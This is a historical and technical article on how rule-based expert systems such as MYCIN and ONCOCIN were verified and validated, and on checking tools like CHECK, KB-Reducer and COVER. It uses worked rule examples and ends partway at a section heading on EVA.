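# How expert-system verification and validation was lost as machine learning displaced rule-based AI

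## What expert systems were and what verification and validation meant

An expert system is a computer program that answers questions in a narrow specialist field by applying a store of explicit knowledge, usually written as if-then rules. Many people call it a knowledge-based system, which emphasizes the knowledge and leaves open whether it amounts to expertise. Companies widely adopted these programs in the 1980s to configure computer orders, advise on corporate tax and support decisions on bank loans. Because a wrong answer could cost money or hurt a patient, researchers developed a field called verification and validation to study how to check the programs.

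Machine learning, in which a program's behavior comes from examples rather than written rules, later displaced expert systems at the center of artificial intelligence (AI), and the literature on checking AI programs shifted with it. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed more than 200 papers from 1985 to 2021 and found that they focused on knowledge-based systems until the early 1990s and shifted toward statistical learning in the 2010s. A count of papers shows where researchers' attention went, but not what happened to the work they had already done.

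### How a rule base reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, came out of Stanford University in the 1970s and advised physicians on which drug to give for a bacterial infection. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the book that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe edited about the project in 1984, describes a program in two main parts. The knowledge base holds what the program has to go on about its subject; where it consists of rules, it is a rule base. The inference engine applies those rules to the facts of a case. Four simplified rules on MYCIN's subject are enough to show the two parts at work:

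1. If the organism stains gram-negative and has the shape of a rod, then it is a gram-negative rod.
2. If the organism grows only without oxygen, then it is anaerobic.
3. If the organism is an anaerobic gram-negative rod and entered the blood from the gut, then it is probably bacteroides.
4. If the organism is probably bacteroides, then recommend a drug that works against anaerobic bacteria.

(Gram staining is a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. Bacteroides is a kind of gut bacterium.)

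Suppose the laboratory reports a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that grows only without oxygen, and the physician thinks it came from the gut. A forward-chaining engine starts from these facts and compares them with the if-parts of the rules. Rules 1 and 2 match, so the engine adds "gram-negative rod" and "anaerobic" to its facts. Those additions make rule 3 match, and its conclusion triggers rule 4.

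MYCIN mostly worked in the opposite direction, by backward chaining, which starts from the goal. To recommend a drug, the engine looks for a rule whose then-part names one and finds rule 4. Rule 4 requires bacteroides, which rule 3 would establish, and rules 1 and 2 would supply most of what rule 3 needs. When the engine reaches items that no rule can supply (the stain, the shape, the need for oxygen, the point of entry), it prompts the physician for them and arrives at the same recommendation as it would working forward.

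The design is attractive because no single rule contains the path from dye test to drug. An ordinary payroll program also embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik pointed out in *Expert Systems* (1986), but its programmers have built in one fixed use for that knowledge. If the knowledge were explicit, the program could also work out how two more deductions would change someone's tax. The drawback is that a new rule can interact with any of the old ones, and real rule bases were large. R1, which configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers, had about 3,500 rules by 1986.

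People wrote those rules by hand. For MYCIN, Shortliffe, then a medical student, got the medical knowledge from two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, and used a quick working prototype to show them the consequences of the rules they had stated. This work became known as knowledge engineering. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes the routine. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer makes the changes, reruns old cases and takes any problems back to the expert. The expert then tries new cases until something goes wrong, and they repeat the process. They stop when a substantial number of new cases turn up no problems.

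The MYCIN team was only partly right to assume that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the rest of the rule base. Some experts wanted to see similar rules first, largely because each rule carried a number for the strength of its evidence, which was hard to choose without something to compare it with. Experts also sometimes had to understand how the engine would use a rule before they could write it well.

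Nobody writes the rules for a learned model. To build one for the same task, a developer would collect records of past infections in which the laboratory had identified the organism, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the records. If the records show that the gut is a likely source of bacteroides, the model may pick up that pattern in training. Since a flexible enough model could simply memorize its training cases, the developer keeps some cases back as a held-out test set and uses them to estimate generalization, which is how well the model does on cases outside its training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning depends on this "one simple trick". When developers compete on a shared test set with a fixed scoring method, they call the test set a benchmark. Kästner (2025),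 in *Machine Learning in Production*, describes the change as one from deduction, which derives conclusions from rules, to induction, which infers rules from data. This changes what an error means, because a single wrong output is a bug in conventional software, whereas a model that gets 90 percent of its test cases right might be pretty good.

### Verification, validation and the levels above them

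The field took its motto from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who said in 1984 that verification is building the system right and validation is building the right system. Preece explains in *Building the Right System Right*, a 1998 review of the methods, that verification checks a system against its specified requirements, while validation checks it against the requirements its users actually have. A specification here is a statement, independent of the program, of what the program must do or must never do. In Kästner's example, a function that returns the next calendar date is correct if it is right for every date in the Gregorian calendar, as its specification requires, but it is useless to a customer who needed the Hebrew calendar.

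Much of the verification of a rule-based system requires no outside knowledge. Suppose someone adds a fifth rule to the four above, under which an anaerobic gram-negative rod from the gut is not bacteroides. Rules 3 and 5 now contradict each other. A person with no medical training can see this, and so can a program that compares rules. Researchers called such suspicious patterns anomalies, and contradiction was only one kind. Now suppose the rules are consistent but none of them covers allergies, so the system recommends a drug the patient cannot take. Comparing the rules with one another will not reveal this problem, but validation, in which physicians judge the system's advice on real cases, may well do so.

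Researchers never used the two terms this consistently. In *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation of KBS* (knowledge-based systems), Lydiard (1992) complained that each author redefined them, which made the approaches hard to compare. Batarseh and colleagues still adopt a definition by which validation determines whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is verification by Preece's definition. A paper's title is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the work it reports was verification or validation.

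An expert system that passes both verification and validation may still fail in use. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) placed the two at the bottom of a five-level hierarchy of quality in their survey and tutorial, *Expert system verification and validation*.

| Level | What it concerns | Invented example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benefit to users, sponsors and the organization | The hospital gains too little to cover the cost |
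| Assessment | Fit with the user beyond correct decisions, such as dialogue, speed and security | A consultation takes longer than the physician has |
| Credibility | How far users believe the system | Physicians ignore advice that is in fact sound |
| Validation | Quality of the system's decisions | The system recommends a drug the patient cannot take |
| Verification | Freedom from errors and agreement with the specification | Two rules draw opposite conclusions from the same facts |

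Each level depends on the one below it, and problems at a lower level often show up at a higher one. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, since users may still not believe a valid system. O'Keefe and O'Leary worried more about the reverse case, in which users trust a poorly validated system because it is fast and has an attractive interface. They also noticed that different groups focused on different levels. Computing professionals rarely looked above the bottom two, operations researchers and other model builders concentrated on validation and credibility, and managers and end users often cared only about the top two.

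The word "evaluation" in the table can be confusing. People in the field already misused it to mean validation, and this misuse has become the norm in machine learning, where evaluating a model usually means measuring its predictions on test data. Kästner classes this as validation.

### Software and model at once

*Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986), a technical report from Virginia Tech, described most validation of expert systems up to then as "ad-hoc, informal, and in some cases of dubious value". Haste and neglect may be part of the reason, but the systems were also hard to check.

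O'Keefe and O'Leary attribute the main difficulty to an expert system being both a piece of software, which has bugs, and a model of human knowledge and reasoning, which is never perfect. Software and models are judged by different standards. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, is invalid if it mistranslates even one legal program. A statistical or economic model only approximates reality, so its builders ask whether it is good enough for a given use. Both standards apply to the infection rules. The engine may apply rule 3 flawlessly, and the rule may contain exactly what the physician dictated, but the physician may be mistaken or have in mind a kind of patient that the rule doesn't mention. When the advice is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the program or the medical knowledge is at fault.

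The experts could not serve as a perfect standard either. Lydiard wrote that all the knowledge in the system would ideally be correct, but that human experts make mistakes and disagree over particular cases, so developers should look for adequacy and estimate how often mistakes occur and how serious each one is. Kästner reasons similarly about learned models, quoting the statistician George Box: "All models are wrong, but some are useful." Kästner groups classic rule-based expert systems with deduction and specifications instead, but by the 1993 account only half of an expert system belongs in that group.

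Lydiard attributed most of the problems to the lack of a specification. Developers used expert systems for tasks that no one could reduce to an algorithm, and because the tasks were ill-defined, so were the requirements. According to Preece, a knowledge engineer might have to build a system even when users could not say what they wanted and the experts could not explain what they knew. Often no earlier program had done the task, so there was no agreed standard of good performance to start from. Developers began with a prototype and gradually expanded it, which made it unclear when to validate. The output was also hard to evaluate. A tester can subtract a predicted number from an observed one, but comparing two pages of tax advice takes another expert, and even then the difference is hard to measure.

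Lydiard concluded that many of these difficulties came more from the complexity of the systems and the way people built them than from rule-based technology. O'Keefe and O'Leary judged that expert systems offered better prospects for automatic verification than other software did, because their knowledge was readable and separate from the engine.

### What it would mean to lose this knowledge

Three signs would suggest that a body of technical knowledge has been lost: later researchers on the same problem do not cite it, they reinvent its methods, and nobody practices it any more. Each sign can also have another explanation. A missing citation may mean only that an idea has become common knowledge. Boehm's pair of definitions, for example, still appears in Kästner's 2025 textbook as everyday vocabulary. Two groups can devise the same check because it is the obvious one to try. A method may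 fall out of use only because the systems it was made for are gone.

The knowledge may also have moved to another field. If people there run the same checks today under another name, silence about them among machine learning researchers is evidence only about machine learning. Or the methods may never have applied to learned models. A model made of fitted numbers has no rules to check for contradictions, so machine learning would have lost nothing it could use. Reinvention is the strongest sign of loss, because if engineers had to invent a method again for learned models, they could have borrowed the original. The answer can differ by method, since a procedure for choosing test cases might carry over even if a rule checker cannot.

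Five explanations compete for why so little appears to have passed into machine learning, and more than one of them may be true.

1. The methods had weak evidence behind them and few users, so there was little reason to adopt them; Preece had only five studies of their effectiveness to review.
2. The research community dispersed, and the people who could have taught the methods went on to other work.
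3. The AI winter, the collapse of funding and interest that followed the boom in expert systems, left a stigma on whatever carried the name.
4. Machine learning came to judge programs by benchmark, so that the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on beating the best existing score, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it, and checks of other kinds lost their place.
5. Learned models are correct in a different sense, since without a specification one can ask how well a model fits its task but not whether it is right.

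## Test cases and the first rule checkers, 1976 to 1987

Builders first checked expert systems the same way they developed them, by running cases and asking experts about the answers. By 1973 the MYCIN team had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through the program, and the physicians on the project were impressed. But according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1984 book about MYCIN, the team did not want to rest its claims on anecdotal praise, so it ran three formal studies.

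In the first study, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed the program's advice on 15 cases and gave it an approval rating of just under 75 percent. That seemed low for an expert program, but the reviewers knew that a computer had produced the advice and may have judged it more strictly than a colleague's. For the second study, the team recruited five reviewers from Stanford and five from other centers, some of whom took more than a year to return their forms. The rules had improved considerably by then, but the rating was again about 75 percent.

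In the third study, on meningitis, MYCIN and nine people, ranging from faculty members to a medical student, each recommended treatment for ten patients. Eight outside specialists judged the recommendations without knowing who had made them. MYCIN did about as well as the infectious-disease faculty, who scored 70 to 80 percent at best. The team had originally wanted the program to reach 90 percent before anyone used it on patients. In 1979 a graduate student, Reed Letsinger, reanalyzed the data and found that two of the specialists could be expected to disagree four times out of ten about whether a treatment was acceptable.

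In the 1994 review *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece names two questions that came out of this early work on MYCIN and R1 (by then better known as XCON). The first is what standard to test an expert system against, and the second is what makes a set of test cases adequate.

The MYCIN team counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong. They didn't judge it by what happened to the patient or which bacterium the laboratory finally grew, because some patients die despite the best available treatment, others recover despite the wrong one, and the laboratory may find a rare organism that no specialist would have expected. This choice is defensible, but the test can't reveal a mistake the experts share.

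The formal studies used 15, 15 and 10 test cases, and each case took up specialists' time. A case tests only the rules it triggers, and a new rule written to fix one case could spoil the advice on another that the system used to handle well. The MYCIN team guarded against this by rerunning old cases, which software engineers call regression testing. These cases could not replace a held-out test set, because the developers had already used them to correct the rules.

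According to Preece, researchers soon concluded that validation was hard and that they needed software to help with it. The rules themselves were also likely to contain faults that a program could find. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, Rushby (1988) quotes the software engineer David Parnas's observation that rules obtained by studying people "turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Developers then add a rule for each case the old ones don't handle, and the program's behavior becomes hard to predict.

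### TEIRESIAS and the typical rule

The first such help at Stanford was TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis built for his doctoral dissertation in 1976. He designed it mainly to let a medical expert correct MYCIN without going through a programmer. Davis points out in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* that the expert often knows nothing about programming, and that assembling the knowledge by hand could take several person-years. With TEIRESIAS, the expert ran a case and said whether the diagnosis was right. If it was wrong, the expert traced the error to the rules responsible and changed them.

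When the expert added a rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with a rule model, a summary of the existing rules that reached the same kind of conclusion, including the conditions they used. For example, if nearly all of MYCIN's rules for identifying an organism had a condition about where it entered the body, and the new rule had none, TEIRESIAS would propose adding one. The expert could accept the addition or explain that this rule was different.

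O'Keefe and O'Leary call this domain-dependent verification, because it relies on knowledge about what the subject's rules should look like. They object that somebody has to check that knowledge too, and that acquiring and maintaining it takes a lot of work. That work was less of a problem for TEIRESIAS, which built its models from the rules already in MYCIN. But the models could then be no better than those rules, and a condition missing from every old rule would also be missing from the model. The method also needed a nearly complete rule base to start from, which the builders of a new system don't have.

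### The Rule Checking Program

ONCOCIN, the next Stanford system, had this difficulty. It advised physicians at the university's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programs, which had written protocols specifying which drugs to give, when, and how to adjust the doses. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the team was still writing them. The program did not need test cases or a working inference engine. It also did not need a model of typical rules, because it looked for faults of form that could occur in a rule base on any subject. Preece writes that it is generally believed to be the first verification tool for knowledge-based systems.

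Each ONCOCIN rule set the value of one item, such as the dose of a drug, in a specified context, such as a particular drug within a particular combination of drugs. The Rule Checking Program first grouped the rules that set the same item in the same context. For each group, it listed every condition its rules used, then built a table with a row for each possible combination of values for those conditions. Each row showed which rules would apply and what they would conclude.

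An invented example with three yes-or-no conditions gives eight rows. Four rules set the dose of a drug:

- Rule A: if the blood count is low and there was no recent radiation, give half the dose.
- Rule B: if there was recent radiation and this is not the first cycle of treatment, give three-quarters.
- Rule C: if this is the first cycle and the blood count is not low, give the full dose.
- Rule D: if the blood count is low and there was recent radiation, give nothing.

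| Row | Low blood count? | Recent radiation? | First cycle? | Rules that apply | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | D | None |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | B and D | Three-quarters or none: conflict |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | A | Half |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | A | Half |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | C | Full |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | B | Three-quarters |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | C | Full |
| 8 | No | No | No | None | No conclusion: missing rule |

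Each of the four rules looks reasonable on its own, but they conflict in row 2, where a patient with a low blood count and recent radiation gets either three-quarters of the dose or nothing. ONCOCIN stopped trying rules once one had set the dose, so the result would depend on the order in which it tried them. No rule covers row 8, the most ordinary patient of the eight, who is in a later cycle with a sufficient blood count and no recent radiation. An expert might easily forget to mention this patient because the answer seems too obvious to state.

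The program also looked for two kinds of unnecessary rule. Suwa and colleagues called rules redundant if they applied in the same situation and reached the same conclusion. A rule is subsumed if another rule reaches the same conclusion with fewer conditions. For example, rule D would subsume a new rule E, "if the blood count is low, there was recent radiation and this is the first cycle, give nothing", because D already covers such patients.

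Suwa and colleagues considered conflict the only one of these faults that was certain to be a real error. A duplicate rule does no harm in a system like ONCOCIN until someone edits one copy and forgets the other. In MYCIN, where rules added up evidence, a duplicate would count the same evidence twice. An expert might write a subsumed rule on purpose, so that the extra condition adds a little more weight. Some apparently missing rules concern patients who can't exist. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the revised account by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe from 1984, gives the example of pregnant men. The program therefore displayed its findings and left the decision to the expert.

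The method also depended on features of ONCOCIN that made its rules unusually easy to tabulate. The program treated every condition as known for certain, whereas MYCIN's rules carried weights. Some rules were marked as defaults, to apply only when the ordinary rules had failed, so the checker did not report a default as conflicting with an ordinary rule. Where a condition was a number, the checker used only the values that appeared in the rules. If cycle 1 was the only cycle in the rules, the table needed just two entries, "1" and "other".

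### What it found in ONCOCIN

The published example from ONCOCIN concerns the dose of cytoxan, a cancer drug, within one drug combination. The team had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had caused problems. The seven rules used three conditions, which gave eight possible combinations. The program found one conflict, one redundant pair and two missing rules. Both missing rules concerned patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose and who were not in their first cycle after significant radiation. The program could write out the conditions of each missing rule in English and leave the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

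Suwa and colleagues report that, over the whole project, the checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules. Most of them arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. The program also proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no sense. When the team discussed why, they realized that they had organized the knowledge poorly, by treating alternative values of a single item as separate yes-or-no items. Both the specialists and the knowledge engineers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

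This is good evidence that the program was useful to the people who built it. But they did not report how many errors it found or how many of its warnings were false, and they did not compare it with testing on cases. We therefore can't tell from the 1982 paper how many of the same faults they would have found by testing on a few dozen patient records.

### CHECK and its three tables

A group at the aerospace company Lockheed took up the idea in CHECK, a program for the Lockheed Expert System, which was a shell (an expert system supplied without its rules) that users could fill with knowledge on any subject. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) presented the first version, which looked for redundant, conflicting and subsumed rules as before, and also for faults in how rules connected. *Checking a Knowledge-Based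 System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) extended the list of problems to check for.

Many of the added checks caught typing errors. If one rule concludes that someone is a "profesor" and the other rules test for "professor", the first rule has an unreachable conclusion, meaning one that nothing else uses. If a rule needs a value that neither the user nor any other rule can supply, it has a dead-end condition and will never apply. CHECK also reported values that were illegal for their item, and legal values that no rule mentioned. If a part can be small, medium or large and the rules cover only small and large, a rule for medium is probably missing.

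*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) explains how CHECK did most of this with three tables, each with a row and a column for every rule. The first table recorded whether the if-parts of each pair of rules were the same, different or contradictory, or whether one contained the other. The second did the same for the then-parts. Two rules were redundant if both their if-parts and their then-parts were the same. If the then-parts were the same and one if-part contained the other, one rule subsumed the other.

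The third table marked each pair of rules in which the then-part of one supplied a condition of the other. In the MYCIN-style rules of the previous section, rule 3 concludes that an organism is probably bacteroides and rule 4 has that conclusion as a condition, so the table would link 3 to 4. Suppose someone adds the rule that an organism which is probably bacteroides is anaerobic. The new rule is bacteriologically sound, but rule 3 already requires the organism to be anaerobic, so each of these two rules now supplies a condition of the other. CHECK found such circularity by following the links until they returned to their starting point. Preece and colleagues note that a loop need not be a fault if the user can supply one of the values from outside, as the laboratory can here.

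CHECK was weaker than the ONCOCIN program in other respects. According to Preece and colleagues, it treated rules as conflicting only if their if-parts were equivalent, so it would not have flagged rules B and D in the dose table. It would also have missed the gap in row 8, because the four rules together mention every possible answer to every question and omit only that combination of answers. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that they had analyzed a wide variety of knowledge bases with CHECK, but Preece and colleagues found no examples in the papers of its use on real ones.

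### Large tables and long chains

The number of comparisons CHECK made was at least manageable, since a rule base with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 124,750 for 500 rules. The ONCOCIN table, which resembled the decision tables that industry later standardized, grows much faster because each added yes-or-no condition doubles its size. Ten conditions give 1,024 rows and twenty give more than a million. In general, *p* conditions with *m* possible values each give *m* to the power *p* combinations. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its contexts divided the rules into small groups, but many systems had no such division. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90 percent of the rules set the same item and would have gone into a single table.

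CHECK followed chains of rules only to find loops, and the ONCOCIN program did not follow them at all, so neither looked for contradictions that arise along a chain. Consider three rules:

1. If the organism grows only without oxygen, then it is anaerobic.
2. If the organism is anaerobic, then use drug X.
3. If the organism grows only without oxygen, then do not use drug X.

Whenever the laboratory reports that an organism grows only without oxygen, the system will conclude both that the physician should use drug X and that the physician should not. CHECK would not detect this contradiction, because rules 1 and 3 have the same if-part but reach different kinds of conclusions, while rules 2 and 3 contradict each other but have different if-parts.

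The ONCOCIN method would put rules 2 and 3 in the same table and report a conflict where both conditions hold. It would not take into account that rule 1 makes the second condition follow from the first, so the table would also include a row for an organism that grows only without oxygen but isn't anaerobic. If rule 3 instead added drug X to a separate list of drugs to avoid, its conclusion would belong to a different table, and the program would never compare rules 2 and 3.

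## Tools that checked whole chains of rules, 1987 to 1994

Tracing each conclusion back to the laboratory findings behind it reveals the contradiction over drug X. "Use drug X" goes back through two rules to the finding that the organism grows only without oxygen, and "do not use drug X" goes back through one rule to the same finding. In the late 1980s, new tools began to do this for whole rule bases. Allen Ginsberg at AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote KB-Reducer. Alun Preece wrote COVER in Britain and developed it further at Concordia University in Montreal, with money from Bell Canada. Lockheed followed CHECK with a much larger project called EVA.

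### Four anomalies in the language of logic

The papers on the first checkers shared no common vocabulary. The CHECK papers, for example, described a search for missing values as a search for "missing rules". Preece and colleagues found it hard to compare tools from such descriptions. Rushby had claimed in 1988 that researchers poorly understood the theory behind the whole approach. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), Preece and Shinghal conceded that the early papers had been unclear, but answered that the checks were straightforward to restate as precise definitions in logic.

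The definitions start from a rule base *R* and three lists that the developers supply. The first list contains every input a user may give the system. The second contains the goals, the conclusions the system may report. The third contains constraints, which are combinations that cannot occur in reality, such as a person who is both male and pregnant. An environment *E* is any set of inputs that violates no constraint. Preece and Shinghal then ask which conclusions *H* follow logically from the rules and the inputs together, written *R* ∪ *E* ⊨ *H*.

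The examples in the table are adapted from Preece's surveys.

| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | For every *E*, the same conclusions follow from *R* with or without the rule | Professors have a PhD. People with a PhD are graduates. Professors are graduates. (The third rule is redundant.) |
| Conflict | For some *E*, everything in one of the forbidden combinations follows from *R* ∪ *E* | Teaching assistants are staff. Enrolled teaching assistants are students. (Constraint: nobody is both staff and a student.) |
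| Circularity | A rule can apply only if the user supplies its own conclusion as an input | People with a degree are graduates. Graduates have a degree. |
| Deficiency | For some *E*, no goal follows from *R* ∪ *E* | Enrolled people without a degree are undergraduates. Enrolled people with a degree are graduate students. (Nothing follows for someone who is not enrolled.) |

Redundancy is defined only by results, so a rule that can never apply, such as one for people who are both undergraduates and graduate students, also counts as redundant. Conflict, which Preece and Shinghal call ambivalence, depends on the constraints the developers have declared. Many universities employ students, so a developer who sees the report about teaching assistants might decide that the rules are fine and the constraint is wrong.

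In his 1994 survey, Preece calls a rule base deficient if it fails to reach a conclusion that it *should* reach. No program can tell from the rules alone what they should conclude, so the formal definition covers only cases where no goal follows at all. Under that definition, a system that recommends one drug to a patient who needs two is not deficient. The formal definitions also exclude rules with numerical weights, so they do not apply to MYCIN.

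### KB-Reducer

Ginsberg's *Knowledge-Base Reduction* (1988) presented a method that could in principle detect every contradiction and redundancy in a rule base written in propositional logic, where each statement is either true or false and contains no variables. AT&T might one day run a nationwide network of expert systems, and Ginsberg wanted users at distant sites to be able to change their local rules safely. The technique came from Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, a program that records the sets of assumptions under which each statement holds.

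Preece illustrates the method with a small rule base, in which a, b and c are inputs:

1. If a or b, then p.
2. If c, then q.
3. If p and q, then r.

KB-Reducer first sorts the rules into levels. A rule belongs to level 0 if all its conditions are inputs. Any other rule goes one level above the highest-level rule it depends on. Rules 1 and 2 are therefore at level 0, and rule 3 is at level 1. Rules that form a loop have no level, because each would have to be at a higher level than the others. The sorting therefore also detects loops, but KB-Reducer can't run its other checks until someone breaks them.

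The program then works up through the levels and computes a label for each conclusion. A label lists all the minimal environments that produce the conclusion, meaning those with no superfluous inputs. The label for p contains {a} and {b}, and the label for q contains {c}. Rule 3 needs both p and q, so the program combines each environment for p with each environment for q. The label for r is therefore {a, c} and {b, c}, or in logical form (a and c) or (b and c). The set {a, b, c} also leads to r, but the program leaves it out because {a, c} is enough. When several rules reach the same conclusion, KB-Reducer merges their environments and again drops any that contain a smaller one.

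Contradictions show up when the program compares labels. Suppose someone adds a rule:

4. If a and d, then not r.

The label for "not r" is {a, d}. Nothing prevents a user from supplying a, c and d together, and the system then concludes both r and not r. KB-Reducer reports this as a potential contradiction because the developers may have forgotten to declare a constraint, such as that c and d can never occur together. If they add that constraint, the report will disappear.

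If the new rule had been "if a, c and d, then not r", its environment {a, c, d} would contain {a, c}. Every case that leads to "not r" would also lead to r, and KB-Reducer would report an outright contradiction. The test for combined environments also catches these cases. But Williamson and Dahl kept both tests in a later version for Boeing, described in *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations* (1993), because they had found that outright contradictions were usually the most troublesome.

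Preece's own fourth rule, "if not r and d, then not p", creates a contradiction that is harder to spot. No rule in this version concludes "not r", so KB-Reducer treats it as a default that holds whenever r cannot be established. Since r needs c and at least one of a and b, it fails if c is absent or if a and b are both absent. The label for "not p" is therefore {not c, d} and {not a, not b, d}. The first is compatible with {a}, which gives p, so a user who supplies a and d but not c will get both p and not p. A person comparing the fourth rule with rule 1 would be unlikely to notice the conflict, since the fourth rule does not mention a, b or c.

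To find redundant rules, KB-Reducer records which rules produced each environment. If a rule is the only source of some environment, the rule base needs it, and the program reports all other rules as redundant. In the example about professors, the second and third rules both help to establish that a professor is a graduate, so the program reports both, although the developer can safely delete only one. The 1988 version of this check was faulty because its results depended on the order in which it computed the labels. Ginsberg later published a corrected procedure.

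The guarantee of finding every contradiction also depended on the inference engine having all the inputs before it started, applying every rule whose conditions held, and never withdrawing a conclusion. ONCOCIN did not meet these assumptions, because it stopped trying rules once one had set the dose. Ginsberg maintained that the analysis was still useful where the assumptions held only roughly. KB-Reducer did not look for missing rules.

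### What the labels cost

An environment can contain each input, its negation or neither, so *n* inputs allow up to 3^*n* environments, or about 8.5 × 10^11 for 25 inputs. Ginsberg expected the worst case to be rare, because someone would have to write rules that distinguished that many combinations, and no hand-built rule base was nearly large enough.

This is reassuring about the extreme case but not about much milder ones, because the number of environments multiplies along a chain. If twenty rules like rule 1 each have two inputs of their own, and one more rule requires all twenty conclusions, the label for the final conclusion has 2^20 minimal environments, more than a million, from only 21 rules.

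Ginsberg's largest test took ten hours, and the surveys differ on the size of its rule base. O'Keefe and O'Leary give 370 rules, while Preece gives 570 in both of his surveys. Ginsberg (1988), in *Theory Revision via Prior Operationalization*, a companion paper from the same conference, reports 367 rules, so 570 is probably an error copied from one survey to the next. The rules were an early set on rheumatology, with 84 inputs and four levels. Their labels held 34,522 environments, far below the theoretical limit of about 10^40.

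| Tool | Rules | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB-Reducer | About 50 | 40 seconds | Ginsberg |
| KB-Reducer | About 150 | 5 minutes | Ginsberg |
| KB-Reducer | 367 | About 10 hours | Ginsberg |
| KB-Reducer3 | 123 | Just over 5 minutes | Williamson and Dahl |
| KB-Reducer3 | 156 | About 120 hours | Williamson and Dahl |

A ten-hour run was acceptable because nobody had to watch it. The Boeing results were more worrying. KB-Reducer3 could handle equations and inequalities, so a rule might apply only if one measurement exceeded another. In the Boeing tests, which used different hardware from Ginsberg's, it took more than a thousand times as long to check 156 rules as to check 123. Williamson and Dahl concluded that the number of rules was a poor guide to the work involved because it did not reflect how densely the rules were connected.

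On most of the rule bases they tried, the program never finished computing labels. They therefore let the analyst interrupt it and check what it had processed so far, which covered roughly two-thirds of the rules in the stalled cases. They also wrote tools to extract a self-contained part of a rule base and check it completely. Preece gives a more favorable account, in which no Boeing system showed the worst-case behavior, though he adds that the tool needed a great deal of computation. Both accounts can be true, since a computation can run much faster than the worst case and still take too long to be useful.

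Arithmetic was another difficulty, because no procedure can decide every question in logic combined with arithmetic. KB-Reducer3 therefore used quick rules of thumb to judge whether an environment was possible. It could miss real anomalies and sometimes reported contradictions that could never happen, so Ginsberg's guarantee no longer held. Williamson and Dahl still thought the results were useful. They were working on a version that would store the labels and recompute only those affected by a change.

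### COVER

COVER ordered its checks by the computing time they needed, from least to most. The first looked up every condition and conclusion in tables of the known inputs, goals and conclusions. It found much the same misspellings and dead ends as CHECK had looked for, in time proportional to the number of rules. The next check compared rules in pairs, so in theory its running time grew with the square of their number. In practice it ran faster, because COVER only had to compare the if-parts of two rules when their then-parts agreed or clashed. The last check searched through chains of rules.

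Checking pairs of rules before chains also made the reports easier to understand. Suppose a rule base contains "if p, then q" and two copies of "if q, then r". A search through chains reports redundancy in every chain that uses either copy, so a single editing mistake could produce pages of warnings. If the developer compares pairs first and deletes the duplicate, those warnings never appear.

To check chains, COVER started from a goal chosen by the user and worked backward, from the rules that concluded the goal to the rules that supplied their conditions, until it reached inputs. Each complete path yielded an environment for the goal, equivalent to an entry in one of KB-Reducer's labels, and COVER compared these environments for redundancy and conflict. According to Preece, the number of environments grows roughly as *s*^*c*, where *s* is the number of rules that set a given item and *c*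 is the length of the chains. With ten rules for each item, chains of two rules give about 100 environments and chains of five give about 100,000.

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five real systems and found no relation between the number of rules and the amount of computation this check needed. None of the systems came near the theoretical worst case, because their chains were short. They suspected that most systems had short chains, in which case further research into faster methods would help only a few. Choosing a goal also reduced the computation, but COVER then checked only the rules relevant to that goal, so a rule it reported as redundant might be essential for another goal.

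COVER was also the first tool that could search for missing rules at a realistic cost. The ONCOCIN checker had listed every combination of values. COVER combined only items that already appeared together in a rule or a chain, and it tried small combinations before large ones. Preece and colleagues illustrate this with three rules:

1. If a person is enrolled and has no degree, the person is an undergraduate.
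2. If a person is not enrolled and has a degree, the person is staff.
3. If a person has a degree and teaches, the person is a professor.

COVER tests enrollment together with degrees, and degrees together with teaching, but not enrollment together with teaching, because no rule connects those two. It finds that the rules reach no conclusion about a person who is not enrolled and has no degree. After finding such a gap, it skips all larger combinations that include it. For a rule base with 144 rules and 49 items, each with three possible values, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations, whereas a complete table would have needed 3^49, or about 2.4 × 10^23.

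For example, if no rule connects allergies with infections, COVER's shorter search will not try the two together. Preece regarded this as a limit on all such programs, since they have only the existing rules to work from. Trying every combination would avoid the problem, but it would overwhelm the developer with cases that make no medical sense.

### EVA and declared incompatibilities

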